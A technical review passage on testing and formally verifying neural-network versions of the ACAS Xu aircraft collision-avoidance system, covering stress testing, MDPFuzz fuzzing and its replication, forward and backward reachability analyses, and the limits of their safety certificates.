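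They tested an FAA prototype of ACAS sXu, the ACAS X variant for small drones. The neural network in this study is part of the search method, while ACAS sXu, as Katz and colleagues describe it, gets its logic from dynamic programming like the rest of the family. The study also used a different failure event, a "small NMAC", which occurs when two aircraft come within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically. That zone has less than 1/600 of the volume of an ordinary NMAC's, so an encounter that counts as an NMAC for the 45 networks could leave ample separation for ACAS sXu.

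### What remains to search when nothing is random

None of these AST studies tested the 45 networks or any other neural compression of ACAS Xu, so they provide no AST result to compare with the collisions that random simulation and backward reachability found in the networks. The failures in the FAA prototypes can't substitute for such a result.

Running AST on the networks under the basic model would also leave most of the method unused. Nothing in that model is random, so each state has exactly one successor and a search tree would have one branch at each node. Every p(x | s) equals 1 and every log-probability equals 0. The total reward is then R_E for an NMAC and −d for a miss, and it depends only on the starting state: the intruder's distance, bearing and heading, the two speeds and, in out-of-plane encounters, the initial τ. A search could therefore vary only the starting state, whereas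 Lee and colleagues fix it and search over what happens next.

A tester could treat the starting state as a single disturbance with its own probability. If all starting states are equally likely, every collision is equally likely too, and AST becomes an ordinary search for the smallest miss distance over five or six numbers. That search may still be hard, because a slight change in the starting state can flip an early advisory from left to right and send the ownship along a different path, making the miss distance jump. A starting state that leads to a wide miss may be right next to one that leads to a collision, and its score would not show this.

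Adding sensor noise or letting the intruder turn at random each second would again give AST disturbances to search over, but the result would then apply under different assumptions. A search that controls the intruder's turns could also find cases where a fast intruder pursues the ownship and the ownship cannot escape, though the likelihood term would penalize them.

### Fuzzing the 45 networks

In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) introduced a tool of the same name that changes only the starting state. They built it for any model that makes a sequence of decisions, and it needs no access to the model's internals. They tried it on driving systems, two games and the 45-network version of ACAS Xu.

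MDPFuzz first simulates encounters from random starting states for two hours to build a pool of starts. It then repeatedly picks a start from the pool, adds a little noise to the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and simulates the new encounter. It picks a start more often if a small change to it made a large difference to the total reward, because such starts are more likely to be near a boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. If the new encounter ends in a collision, MDPFuzz records it. Otherwise, it adds the new start to the pool if the reward fell or if the sequence of states differs enough from earlier ones. To test this, it fits a statistical model to past sequences and calls a new one "fresh" if its density is below a threshold. Unlike AST, MDPFuzz doesn't account for how likely an encounter is in real airspace.

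In three 12-hour runs on ACAS Xu, MDPFuzz tried an average of 161,543 changed starting states per run and found an average of 135.7 collisions, or about one per 1,190 attempts. This is roughly 100 times the rate that Sheikhi and Bak found when they randomized all variables for in-plane encounters. We can't use this comparison to measure the benefit of guidance, because the starting states differ and many of the fuzzer's collisions may be close copies of one another. Pang and colleagues also describe the failure only as a collision between aircraft, which may not match the NMAC definition.

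The researchers say that every starting state they used was solvable, meaning that the best possible actions would have avoided the collision. If so, the networks are at fault for every collision. For the driving simulator, the researchers cite a built-in validation step as support. For ACAS Xu, they say the states were solvable and give a speed limit of 1,100 ft/s, but they don't explain how they checked that the collisions were avoidable.

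#### Does novelty help?

Pang and colleagues credit the novelty test with much of MDPFuzz's success. On ACAS Xu, MDPFuzz performed about equally with and without the test for the first four hours. The version without it then found almost nothing new and ran out of useful starts, while the full version found 37 more collisions in the remaining eight hours.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to the opposite conclusion. They found that a simpler version of MDPFuzz found more failures on ACAS Xu than the full version. They had to add the simpler version to the original code themselves, because the published code for ACAS Xu lacked it and the comparison couldn't be repeated without it. The published code also did not match the algorithm in the MDPFuzz paper, but the most serious bugs were in one of the games, so they don't directly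 undermine the ACAS Xu count.

They then rewrote both versions from scratch and added random testing as a baseline, with 5,000 tests per method and five repetitions. Both fuzzers found more ACAS Xu failures than random testing. On average, the simpler one found 2.75 times as many as full MDPFuzz, though its results varied widely between repetitions. Each method ran the same number of simulations, so the time MDPFuzz spends measuring novelty can't explain the gap. Changing the novelty model's settings made little difference.

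Mazouni and colleagues suspect that Pang and colleagues created their simpler version by switching off the novelty rule while leaving its slow calculations running. That version would have tested fewer encounters in 12 hours, but this doesn't obviously explain why it stalled after four. The replication is better evidence on this point because it repeats the comparison under equal budgets and includes a random baseline.

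Counting failures may still undervalue novelty. A fuzzer that stays close to known collisions can find many similar ones, while one that looks for new behaviour may find fewer collisions but more kinds. In Mazouni and colleagues' plots of the ACAS Xu failures, some clusters were found by all the methods and others appear distinct to one method. The plots reduce the data to two dimensions, so they can't establish how different the collisions are, but they suggest that the method with the highest count doesn't replace the others.

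#### Repairing the networks

Pang and colleagues also used the collisions to retrain the networks. They labelled the dangerous moments by hand with actions that would have avoided the collision and mixed these sequences with randomly sampled ones. A new 12-hour run of MDPFuzz then found 29 collisions, down from 139. On 3,000 ordinary starting states, the average reward barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

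Retraining removed many of the failures that this fuzzer could find. The new test used the same kind of search that had supplied the training data, so it is weaker evidence about collisions elsewhere in the state space. An average over 3,000 ordinary encounters could easily miss a rare new failure. The repaired networks are also a different controller, so collisions and proofs reported for the original 45 networks may not apply to them.

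## Certifying chosen encounters with forward reachability

A simulation follows one encounter at a time, so safe runs can't rule out a collision in an encounter that wasn't simulated. Forward reachability analyzes a whole set of encounters together, starting from every position, heading and speed that the tester wants to cover. For each decision in turn, it computes a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach after that decision. If none of these sets touches the NMAC zone, the analysis certifies the whole starting set as safe.

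Two research groups have applied forward reachability to the five networks that handle encounters at equal altitude. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues certified ten encounters they had chosen, each with some uncertainty about where the ownship starts. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues fixed both speeds, let the intruder come from any direction, and certified about 90 percent of the starting states.

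### One control step

The analysis keeps a list of sets of aircraft states. Each set comes with the advisory that the ownship is flying at that moment. For every set on the list, one control step goes as follows:

1. Move the aircraft. The turn rate stays constant until the next decision, so the equations of motion give a set that contains every position and heading at the end of the step. A larger set can cover all the moments in between.
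2. Convert the positions into network inputs: the distance ρ = √(Δx² + Δy²), the angle to the intruder and the relative heading. The two speeds pass through unchanged.
3. Select the network that belongs to the current advisory, and calculate a lower and an upper bound for each of its five scores over the whole set of inputs.
4. Strike out every advisory whose score is certain to be higher than some other advisory's. The rest are possible, because the lowest score wins.
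5. Copy the set once for each possible advisory, or cut it into parts that each lead to one advisory, and put the results on the list for the next step.

The analysis has to record which advisory belongs to which set. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, the journal version of their study from January 2023, gives an example in which every set allows two advisories. By the tenth step, trying every set with every advisory would produce 781,250 sets, while recording the pairs produces 512. The pairing also excludes encounters that never happen, such as a strong right turn from a position where the networks could only have advised a left one.

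Even 512 sets would double with each further step. The method works because most sets allow only one advisory most of the time.

### How false states get in

The computed sets are over-approximations, and the simplest kind is a box, which stores a separate range for each variable. In an example from Clavière and colleagues, the intruder is 8,000 to 8,500 ft ahead of the ownship and up to 20 ft to the left. Its relative heading is between 3.10 and 3.14 radians, so the two aircraft are flying in almost opposite directions. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s.

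If both aircraft fly straight for one second, the gap between them shrinks by about 1,300 ft. In that time, an intruder with a heading of 3.14 drifts about 1 ft to the left, and one with a heading of 3.10 drifts about 25 ft. The new box runs from 1 to 45 ft to the left, with the same range of headings as before. It includes an intruder 45 ft to the left with a heading of 3.14, but no encounter in the starting set leads to this state, because only intruders with a heading near 3.10 get that far. The analysis still has to carry the state forward, and the networks may give an advisory there that they would not give in any real encounter.

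The bounds on the scores are a second source of looseness. In a made-up example, the score for clear of conflict lies between 10 and 14, the score for weak left lies between 13 and 17, and the other three are above 20. The first two ranges overlap, so the analysis has to follow both advisories. But the two scores might rise and fall together, with weak left always exactly 3 points higher. The networks would then always choose clear of conflict, and every state on the weak-left branch would be false.

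Plain interval arithmetic cannot account for this because it tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, even though x − x is always 0. Clavière and colleagues use the tool ReluVal, which reduces the problem by writing the scores as formulas in the inputs for as long as it can.

They also limit the list to five sets for each starting box. When there are more, their program merges the two closest sets that share an advisory into the smallest box containing both. This keeps the running time roughly proportional to the length of the encounter, but it can greatly reduce precision. If the intruder passes on the left in one set and on the right in the other, the merged box can include the ownship's position, which counts as a collision.

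An overlap with the NMAC zone proves nothing by itself. As an extreme example, a single box around all the points 8,000 ft from the ownship also contains the ownship. An analysis that started from that box would report a possible collision before either aircraft had moved, even though every intruder position the box was meant to cover is 8,000 ft away.

An overlap therefore gives only the verdict "possibly unsafe". Splitting the starting set can remove a false overlap, because smaller boxes contain fewer false combinations.

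### Star sets

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use star sets, which preserve links between variables that a box throws away. A star set consists of a centre c, some basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d

For an ownship whose starting position is uncertain by 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forward or back, c is the expected position. The two basis vectors point sideways and forward, and the constraints are −5,000 ≤ α₁ ≤ 5,000 and −200 ≤ α₂ ≤ 200. If two variables both depend on α₁, the star set preserves that relationship no matter how many times the set moves.

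Two exact operations on star sets are enough to follow a set through a ReLU network without error. The first multiplies every point by a matrix and adds a vector, as a layer's weights and biases do. It changes c and the basis vectors but not the constraints. The second cuts the set along a flat boundary, which adds one constraint. It is needed when a ReLU unit's input can have either sign, and it splits the set into one part for each sign.

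Exact analysis can produce many pieces, because each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units and every unit that could be either active or inactive may double the count. One of the two tools in the study, nnenum, therefore starts with quick, loose bounds. If these leave only one advisory possible, it moves on. Otherwise, it switches to exact analysis and cuts the set into parts that each lead to a single advisory. The cuts make later steps easier, since a smaller set is less likely to need cutting again.

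Step 2 is still awkward because square roots and angles are not linear. The other tool, NNV, treats the distance and the two angles as extra state variables with their own differential equations, so the state grows from six variables to nine. Nnenum instead simulates the motion inside each set and fits a linear approximation to the network inputs there. The fit is good when the set is small, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that the computed sets closely resemble ordinary simulations. But neither version of the study gives a bound on the fit's error. Without one, nnenum's sets are not guaranteed to contain every reachable state, so its certificates fall slightly short of proof.

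### Ten encounters, mostly on a collision course

The ten encounters cover a range of directions and speeds. In nine of them the two aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because aviation rules normally keep opposing traffic at different altitudes. Within each encounter, both speeds and both headings are exact, and only the ownship's starting position varies. The intruder flies straight. The networks run every two seconds, half as often as in the other closed-loop studies of them.

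The last column of the table is calculated from the published speeds and headings. It gives the share of the larger starting area, ±5,000 ft by ±200 ft, from which the aircraft would come within 500 ft of each other if neither turned.

| Encounter | Ownship (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) | Starting distance (ft) | NMAC if neither turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | 955 | 1,050 | 43,736 | 100% |
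| Right abeam | 609 | 750 | 43,736 | 100% |
| Right isosceles | 1,146 | 1,145 | 87,472 | 26% |
| Left gaining | 205 | 600 | 43,736 | 14% |
| Left closing | 362 | 300 | 43,736 | 14% |
| Right closing | 636 | 450 | 43,736 | 14% |
| Intruder tail chase | 463 | 900 | 43,736 | 10% |
| Ownship tail chase | 497 | 60 | 43,736 | 10% |
| Head-on | 600 | 600 | 120,000 | 10% |
| Right gaining | 100 | 200 | 43,736 | Almost none |

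The two abeam cases are the most informative, because every start in them would end in an NMAC without the networks. In a tail chase, most of the starting area lies too far to one side for a collision. The right gaining case hardly tests the networks, because a collision course would need an ownship speed of about 116 ft/s. At the published 100 ft/s, the intruder misses the expected position by roughly 4,500 ft.

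In their 2021 paper, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues certified all ten encounters with both tools. Nnenum handled the full starting area of ±5,000 by ±200 ft, but NNV handled only ±100 ft in each direction, one hundredth of that area. In the intruder tail chase, where the intruder comes up from behind, NNV ran out of memory when the position varied in both directions, so they varied only the sideways position.

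The NNV runs also began partway through the encounter. To save computing time, the researchers simulated one flight from the expected starting point to a moment shortly before the first turn, then added the ±100 ft and started the proof there. The earlier part was checked only along that single simulated path, although little can go wrong there if the networks keep advising the ownship to fly straight.

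The journal version gives both tools the full starting area, and both certify all ten encounters again. The ownship always stays much farther from the intruder than the required 500 ft. When the intruder comes from one side, the networks turn the ownship toward the other. When the intruder approaches head-on, the ownship makes only weak right turns and starts them about 60,000 ft from the intruder, close to the outer limit of the networks' range. In the ownship tail chase, where the ownship overtakes a very slow intruder, the ownship goes left if it starts more than about 2,000 ft to the left of the intruder's line, and otherwise goes right.

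On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call this a difference of about four orders of magnitude, but their averages give a factor of roughly 820, which is closer to three. They attribute most of the difference to nnenum splitting sets only when necessary and to its simpler treatment of motion. By their figures, about half a million ordinary simulations could be run in 172 seconds, or one for every 8 square feet of the starting area. A search that dense would probably find any sizeable dangerous area, but it couldn't certify the points between those simulated.

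#### Two tools, two flight paths

The tools give different results for what the ownship does in two of the ten encounters, the head-on case and the intruder tail chase. At one step in the head-on case, nnenum finds only the clear-of-conflict advisory, while NNV also finds weak right near the middle of the set.

Extra advisories alone would not be alarming, since a looser analysis would find more of them, but the two tools' ordinary simulations also differ. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 random starts for each encounter. In the intruder tail chase, the ownship's sideways position differed by 243 ft on average and by up to about 1,100 ft. In the head-on case, the average was 72 ft. The difference was a quarter of a foot in left abeam and practically zero in the other seven encounters.

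They suggest that different equation solvers or small differences in the motion model are responsible. That is plausible because the aircraft are on the same line in both encounters, where a tiny numerical difference can change when or in which direction the ownship turns. After that, the paths separate quickly.

Both tools find a wide margin on both paths, so the disagreement doesn't overturn the certificates. But it does mean that a certificate applies to one program's implementation of the controller and motion, because near a boundary between two advisories, another implementation of the same equations can produce a different flight path.

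### Every direction from 8,000 ft

Clavière and colleagues begin an encounter when the ownship's sensors first detect the intruder, assumed to be at 8,000 ft. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s with a clear-of-conflict advisory, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600 ft/s. The intruder can start anywhere on the 8,000 ft circle around the ownship, with any heading that takes it inside. The networks run once per second, but the researchers allow a full second for the calculation, so an advisory based on the current state takes effect one second later.

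Their analysis covers every instant, not just the moments of decision. It divides each second into ten parts and computes a box that contains all the states within each part, so no NMAC can slip through between two checks. They present the result as the first sound safety guarantee for the neural version of ACAS Xu. (The earlier closed-loop analysis they compare it with, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), concerned HorizontalCAS.)

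The researchers cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the headings into 316 intervals of 0.01 radians, giving 198,764 starting boxes. When the analysis couldn't certify a box, they split it into eight by halving both position coordinates and the heading, then tried again. They did this at most twice, so one starting box could become 64.

They certified 90.3 percent of the starting states after about 12 days on a machine with two 12-core processors. They report only this final share, so it is unclear how much of it came from the splitting.

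The unproved states were concentrated to the front left and front right of the ownship. The certified share there was about 75 percent, compared with 85 to 100 percent elsewhere. A 500 ft stretch of the circle took about 14 hours to analyze in these areas and usually less than 20 minutes in others. The map was roughly symmetrical between left and right. Clavière and colleagues conclude that the most critical intruders approach from the front left or front right rather than from straight ahead. They suggest using the map in flight to switch the ownship to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

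#### What the unproved tenth contains

If neither aircraft turned, only about 3 percent of the starting states would lead to an NMAC, because many intruders start behind a faster ownship and many others cross well clear of it. About 97 percent of the states would therefore be free of an NMAC with no controller at all, compared with the 90.3 percent proved safe with the networks. The unproved part is roughly three times as large as the part that would be dangerous if neither aircraft turned. The networks may well resolve most of the dangerous encounters, but the overall percentage isn't enough to establish that.

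Some states may be unproved only because the analysis stops after 20 seconds. A starting state counts as proved only if the intruder also leaves the 8,000 ft circle within that time. This can be too short for slow approaches, although Clavière and colleagues consider it long enough given the speeds. For example, an intruder that starts 57 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose, with a heading 45 degrees to the left of the ownship's, approaches at only about 500 ft/s and would need almost 32 seconds to cross the circle in straight flight. The analysis would stop while the intruder was still inside, and the state would remain unproved even if the two aircraft were never close.

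In straight flight, about 12 percent of all starting states would miss the 20-second limit. They lie mostly between the front quarters and the sides, overlapping the areas where the certified share was lowest. The networks' turns change these times, so the figure is only a guide, but it is similar to the whole unproved share. A longer time limit would show how much of the map reflects danger rather than slow encounters.

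Encounters that take longer are also harder to analyse. An intruder straight ahead reaches the ownship in about six seconds, and a crossing one can take twice as long. Each extra second makes the computed reachable set looser and can add branches to the list of possible advisories. The map may therefore reflect the difficulty of the analysis rather than a weakness in the networks, which would be less worrying.

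At least one unproved state is a real NMAC, though. Suppose the intruder starts exactly ahead and flies straight at the ownship. They pass each other after about 6.2 seconds. No turn can begin during the first second, and a strong turn for the remaining 5.2 seconds moves the ownship only about 490 ft sideways, which is inside the 500 ft limit. No sequence of the five advisories can do better, so no controller could have achieved 100 percent from these starting conditions. Late detection combined with the one-second delay causes the problem, which affects a narrow region around the head-on case. The ten encounters above leave the networks far more room to avoid the intruder.

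Simulating from the unproved boxes would be a quick way to find other collisions. Clavière and colleagues leave this search for future work.

#### 75 percent against 100 percent

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compare their results with this study, noting that the earlier method verified only about 75 percent of the area when the intruder came from the side, while star sets verified all of it in seven such encounters. They take this as evidence that star sets are tighter and scale better.

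Star sets are probably tighter than boxes, for the reasons above, but this comparison doesn't measure by how much because the two groups solved different problems. One group had to cover every heading, with an intruder first seen at 8,000 ft, a delayed response and a proof for every instant. The other used one exact heading per encounter and gave the networks at least 43,736 ft in which to act. The 90.3 percent also covers a continuous range of directions, which ten separate encounters do not. A fair test would run both methods on the same starting states.

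### Later work and the problem of speed

*Verification of machine learning based cyber-physical systems*, a 2022 follow-up to the 8,000 ft study by the same group, compares exact and approximate methods for controllers made of several networks. One test case is collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. Exact methods remove the looseness in the scores, but not the looseness from computing the aircraft's motion or converting positions to angles.

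In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues use nnenum to determine which advisories are possible at each step, and a program called Verse to compute how the aircraft move. Verse can handle several aircraft and complicated motion because it learns from simulations how far neighbouring paths can drift apart. A bound learned this way is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability it holds for nearly all paths. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the measured position of the intruder, and since such noise has no upper limit, no bounded set can contain every possible measurement. A "safe" result from this method is therefore strong statistical evidence, but not a certificate in the sense of the two studies above.

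Those studies also assume perfect turns. In their 2023 benchmark proposal, Sheikhi and Bak list several ways to relax this assumption, such as weak turns anywhere between 1.3 and 1.7 degrees per second, position errors of 100 ft, and a delay of up to a quarter of a second before each advisory takes effect. They also provide a detailed F-16 model with 16 state variables for each aircraft. Any of these would make the sets grow in every step. In the ten certified encounters, the motion itself adds almost no uncertainty because speed and heading are known exactly, so a given sequence of advisories shifts the whole starting area by the same amount without stretching it.

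The largest gap is speed. Each certificate from either group holds for one exact pair of speeds, while the networks accept any ownship speed from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and any intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s. Repeating the 8,000 ft analysis for every combination of speed intervals 50 ft/s wide would take 528 runs. At 12 days each, the same machine would need about 17 years. The intervals would still be too wide, because an uncertainty of 50 ft/s in one speed grows into 1,000 ft of position after 20 seconds, which is the full width of the NMAC zone. Encounters that start beyond 60,760 ft last much longer than 20 seconds.

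This is why Sheikhi and Bak believe that current verification tools can't handle the full problem, in which all speeds, positions and headings can vary. They propose starting with smaller versions in which only one or two quantities are uncertain. They also mention that changing the controller to round its inputs to a grid is an alternative that scales better. Bak and Tran did this and ran the analysis backward from the collision.

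## Certifying all encounter angles at fixed speeds

With both speeds fixed, three numbers describe the intruder's position and heading relative to the ownship, so it is practical to divide all positions and headings into small cells and analyse every cell. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford did this for HorizontalCAS, the open-source system modelled on early ACAS Xu. They certified it against an intruder coming from any direction on any heading, if the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exact rates. The proof failed when there were small errors in the turn rates or in the intruder's measured position, and retraining the networks restored part of it.

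### The HorizontalCAS networks

The researchers built HorizontalCAS because some of the ACAS X systems were still under development and not public. They calculated a new score table for an ownship at 200 ft/s, an intruder at 185 ft/s and distances up to 50,000 ft. They then trained 40 networks to imitate it, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and eight values of τ (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds). Values of τ in between round down, so at 39 seconds the system uses the 30-second network.

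Each network has three inputs, five hidden layers of 25 ReLU units and five outputs. It has about 2,800 weights and biases, roughly a fifth as many as each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. HorizontalCAS gives the same advisory as its table 97.9 percent of the time.

The proof required changing the networks' inputs. ACAS Xu's networks take the intruder's distance and angle, which makes the motion equations hard to bound tightly, so the researchers trained networks that take the distance ahead and the distance to the side instead.

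### From cell to cell

The method has five steps:

1. Divide the positions and headings into cells. The final grid has one-degree heading intervals and smaller position cells near the NMAC zone and on the way to it.
2. For each cell, network and advisory, use the verification tool ReluVal to determine whether the network gives that advisory anywhere in the cell.
3. For each advisory possible in a cell, calculate a box that contains every state the aircraft could reach one second later. Mark every cell that this box overlaps as reachable.
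4. Start with all cells at τ = 80 seconds and repeat step 3 as τ counts down. At each step, add the cells at the edge of the sensing range, because an intruder far away could arrive there with less vertical separation left.
5. Stop if an NMAC cell becomes reachable, or if the set of reachable cells no longer changes after τ has reached zero.

The first two steps don't depend on how the aircraft move, so they only need to run once. To test a different turn rate, the analyst repeats the later steps with the same list of advisories.

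If the set stops changing, the guarantee has no time limit. Once τ is zero, every step uses the same five networks and the same rules of motion, so a set of cells that leads back to itself will keep doing so. A set might also cycle without settling, but in the reported experiments it always settled.

Step 2 requires a verification tool because sampling can miss an advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, tested this on a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the problem into 341,523 cells and tried 100 random points in each. Sampling missed one possible action in one cell. ReluVal found every possible action in all the cells in 73 seconds, while Reluplex, the older tool, took about 16 hours.

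HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells. With 40 networks and five advisories, that makes 14.8 billion checks, which took 227 CPU-hours, or about 55 microseconds each. Bak and Tran, who later analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute, cite both figures correctly but describe the 227 hours as the time for the whole analysis. In the original, it covers only step 2.

The number of cells grows quickly with each added variable. Dividing each of the two speeds into ten intervals would multiply the count by 100, to 7.4 billion. Julian (2020), in *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, identifies this poor scaling as a limitation of the method.

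### What the certificate covers

A single number, δ, sets how far each turn rate may differ from its nominal value. It applies to the ownship's turns, to its straight flight under a clear-of-conflict advisory, and to the intruder's straight flight.

With δ = 0, the proof succeeds. By the time τ reaches zero, an empty region surrounds the ownship, and it remains when the set settles 115 seconds later. The guaranteed separation is 1,046 ft, more than twice the 500 ft required. The analysis checks positions only once a second, but at these speeds the distance can shrink by no more than 385 ft/s, so aircraft that are at least 1,046 ft apart at every check stay more than 850 ft apart in between.

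These assumptions are much narrower than the ones behind the score table. In the table's model, the intruder can turn at up to 1 degree per second, and the ownship can turn at up to 1.5 degrees per second when it is clear of conflict. In the proof, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship flies straight when clear of conflict. The researchers expected to need tighter limits, because the table balances the risk of an NMAC against a penalty for alerting, while a proof has to exclude every NMAC, however unlikely. The proof also sets strong turns at exactly 3.5 degrees per second, so it does not cover turns at 3 degrees per second, the value the table's model centres them on.

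The researchers also tested how long HorizontalCAS could ignore an intruder, for example while avoiding another one. They removed a circle of nearby positions from the starting set and ran the analysis again. An NMAC cell was still reachable when the circle extended 10,000 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it, but the proof succeeded when the circle extended 11,600 ft ahead. An intruder approaching head-on from 11,600 ft is about 30 seconds away.

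### Paths that no aircraft can fly

When the researchers raised δ slightly above zero, the analysis reached an NMAC cell. They do not give the exact value of δ. The verdict for these encounters is "possibly unsafe", because a path through the cells need not match any real flight.

If a cell covers relative headings from 40 to 41 degrees and the ownship makes a weak turn of exactly 1.5 degrees, the headings shift to between 38.5 and 39.5 degrees. This range overlaps two cells, so the analysis keeps everything from 38 to 40 degrees. After another such turn, it keeps 36 to 39 degrees. After ten turns it covers 11 degrees, though the real headings still span only one. Positions spread in the same way. In the analysis, a path can enter a cell at one edge and leave from the opposite edge without the intruder flying the distance between them.

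Even a tiny turn-rate error makes this worse. Suppose each aircraft can turn at up to 0.01 degrees per second in either direction. After one second, relative headings of 40 to 41 degrees become 39.98 to 41.02, which overlaps the next cell on each side. The cell model then includes all of both neighboring cells, so the range grows by one degree in each direction every second, 50 times as fast as it really could. This may be why a slight increase in δ was enough to make the proof fail.

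The researchers also failed to certify HorizontalCAS when both aircraft had the same speed. They attribute this to the cell model, in which the intruder can get closer than it really could. The model introduces false heading changes, so an intruder that should fly straight can turn and chase the ownship.

The paper reports no simulations of the flagged encounters, so none of them is a confirmed collision.

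Julian and Kochenderfer did compare proof with simulation for the hill-climbing car, where a random disturbance could push against the car's acceleration. The proof held for disturbances up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations in which the disturbance always opposed the car, the car still reached the top at every disturbance level below 0.5. The gap between proof and simulation could be smaller or larger for HorizontalCAS, because it depends on the size of the cells.

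#### The same networks on a finer grid

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the method to 50 networks trained on an early table for ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. They fixed the ownship's speed at 186 ft/s and the intruder's at 142 ft/s, and kept the strong turn of 3.5 degrees per second.

The reachability analysis could not prove that the networks were safe with 6.86 million cells, but it proved at least 1,000 ft of separation with 34.6 million. The networks and the motion model were the same both times, so the paths that blocked the first proof did not lead to any real collision.

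They also analysed the original table in place of the networks. The figures below are the horizontal separations the method guarantees. The first two columns of results include intruders that start above or below the ownship, and the last two cover only in-plane encounters.

| δ (degrees per second) | Networks, all encounters | Table, all encounters | Networks, in-plane | Table, in-plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
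| 0 | 1,000 ft | 781 ft | 2,601 ft | 2,756 ft |
| 0.1 | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2,545 ft | 1,789 ft |
| 0.2 | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2,438 ft | 1,778 ft |
| 0.3 | not reported | not reported | 993 ft | 541 ft |
| 0.4 | not reported | not reported | 922 ft | 485 ft |
| 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 820 ft | 460 ft |

In-plane encounters are easier to certify because every intruder starts at the edge of the sensing range. An intruder at a different altitude can start directly above the ownship, in which case the networks must create horizontal separation before τ runs out.

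Irfan and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that compressing the table did not make it less safe. But each figure is only a lower limit on the real separation, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The table might keep aircraft just as far apart as the networks do but be harder to analyse with this grid. For the same reason, the 475 ft at δ = 0.2 does not mean the networks are unsafe.

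The study also shows that open-loop and closed-loop results can be only loosely related. In a separate test of single network calls, Irfan and colleagues sampled regions in which the table always gives the same advisory. For one network, they could confirm that advisory in only 67 percent of the sampled volume. The closed-loop proof still succeeded, but it covers only one pair of speeds, while the single-call test covered the full range.

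### Changing the controller to restore the proof

The HorizontalCAS researchers got a stronger guarantee by lowering the penalty for alerting, recalculating the table and training new networks on it. The new networks alert over a larger area and keep the aircraft farther apart, but they also alert more often. The researchers do not report how much more often.

The method certified the retrained networks for δ = 0.2, so the guarantee now covers weak turns of 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second and an intruder that turns at up to 0.2 degrees per second. The allowance for the intruder is still narrow, because at that rate and 185 ft/s its tightest circle has a radius of about 53,000 ft, which is more than the sensing range.

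The proof failed when the researchers added sensor error. They let the intruder's measured position be wrong by up to 5 percent of its distance, or 500 ft at 10,000 ft, and enlarged each cell by that error before checking which advisories were possible in it. ReluVal then took about 100 times as long. In many cells, both strong left and strong right were possible regardless of the previous advisory, so the analysis could not rule out a controller that keeps reversing until the aircraft collide.

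A real encounter would follow that pattern only if the measurement errors kept changing exactly as needed to trigger each reversal. The researchers suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or adding a rule against repeated ones, but they do not report a HorizontalCAS proof with either change.

They did test such a rule on VerticalCAS, a companion system with nine networks that tells a pilot to climb or descend. VerticalCAS tolerated imprecise flying better than HorizontalCAS. Its nominal accelerations are 12 to 13 ft/s² for advisories other than clear of conflict, and the proof held when the pilot's acceleration was off by up to 5 ft/s². At that limit, the guaranteed vertical separation when horizontal separation was lost was 101 ft, one foot above the NMAC threshold. At 6 ft/s², it fell to 12 ft.

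The VerticalCAS proof failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond, even with exact accelerations. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the networks advise a descent. The pilot is still following an earlier advisory and climbs past the intruder. The networks then advise a climb, but the pilot may only now start following the previous advice to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft collide.

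The delay model is pessimistic because it lets the pilot follow any advisory from the last three seconds, including whichever is worst at that moment. Even under this model, a rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof. The rule is separate from the networks, so the analysis must track past reversals as well as recent advisories. The researchers report no pilot-delay test for HorizontalCAS, so its certificate applies only if the ownship responds to each advisory immediately.

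## Working backward from collisions to find or rule out their causes

A forward analysis follows every encounter in its starting set, although most never come near a collision. Bak and Tran instead started from all the states that count as an NMAC and worked out which states one second earlier could have led to them, then which states could have led to those, and so on. A path that reaches back to a state where the intruder is still out of range is a candidate for a real collision. If no path gets that far, no encounter that begins out of range ends in an NMAC.

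The backward analysis covered the 45 networks with both speeds, the intruder's direction and the time to loss of vertical separation (τ) all varying at once, which the forward studies could not do. It was intended to prove the networks safe, but the search found collisions, usually in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

### Rounding before the network runs

To step backward, the analyst has to know which states make a network issue a given advisory. Bak and Tran made this easy by changing the controller to a quantized one, which rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. All states in a grid cell then get the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. The method therefore needs no neural network verification tool and avoids the floating-point errors that can invalidate such a tool's proofs. It also works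 for networks of any size with any type of layer.

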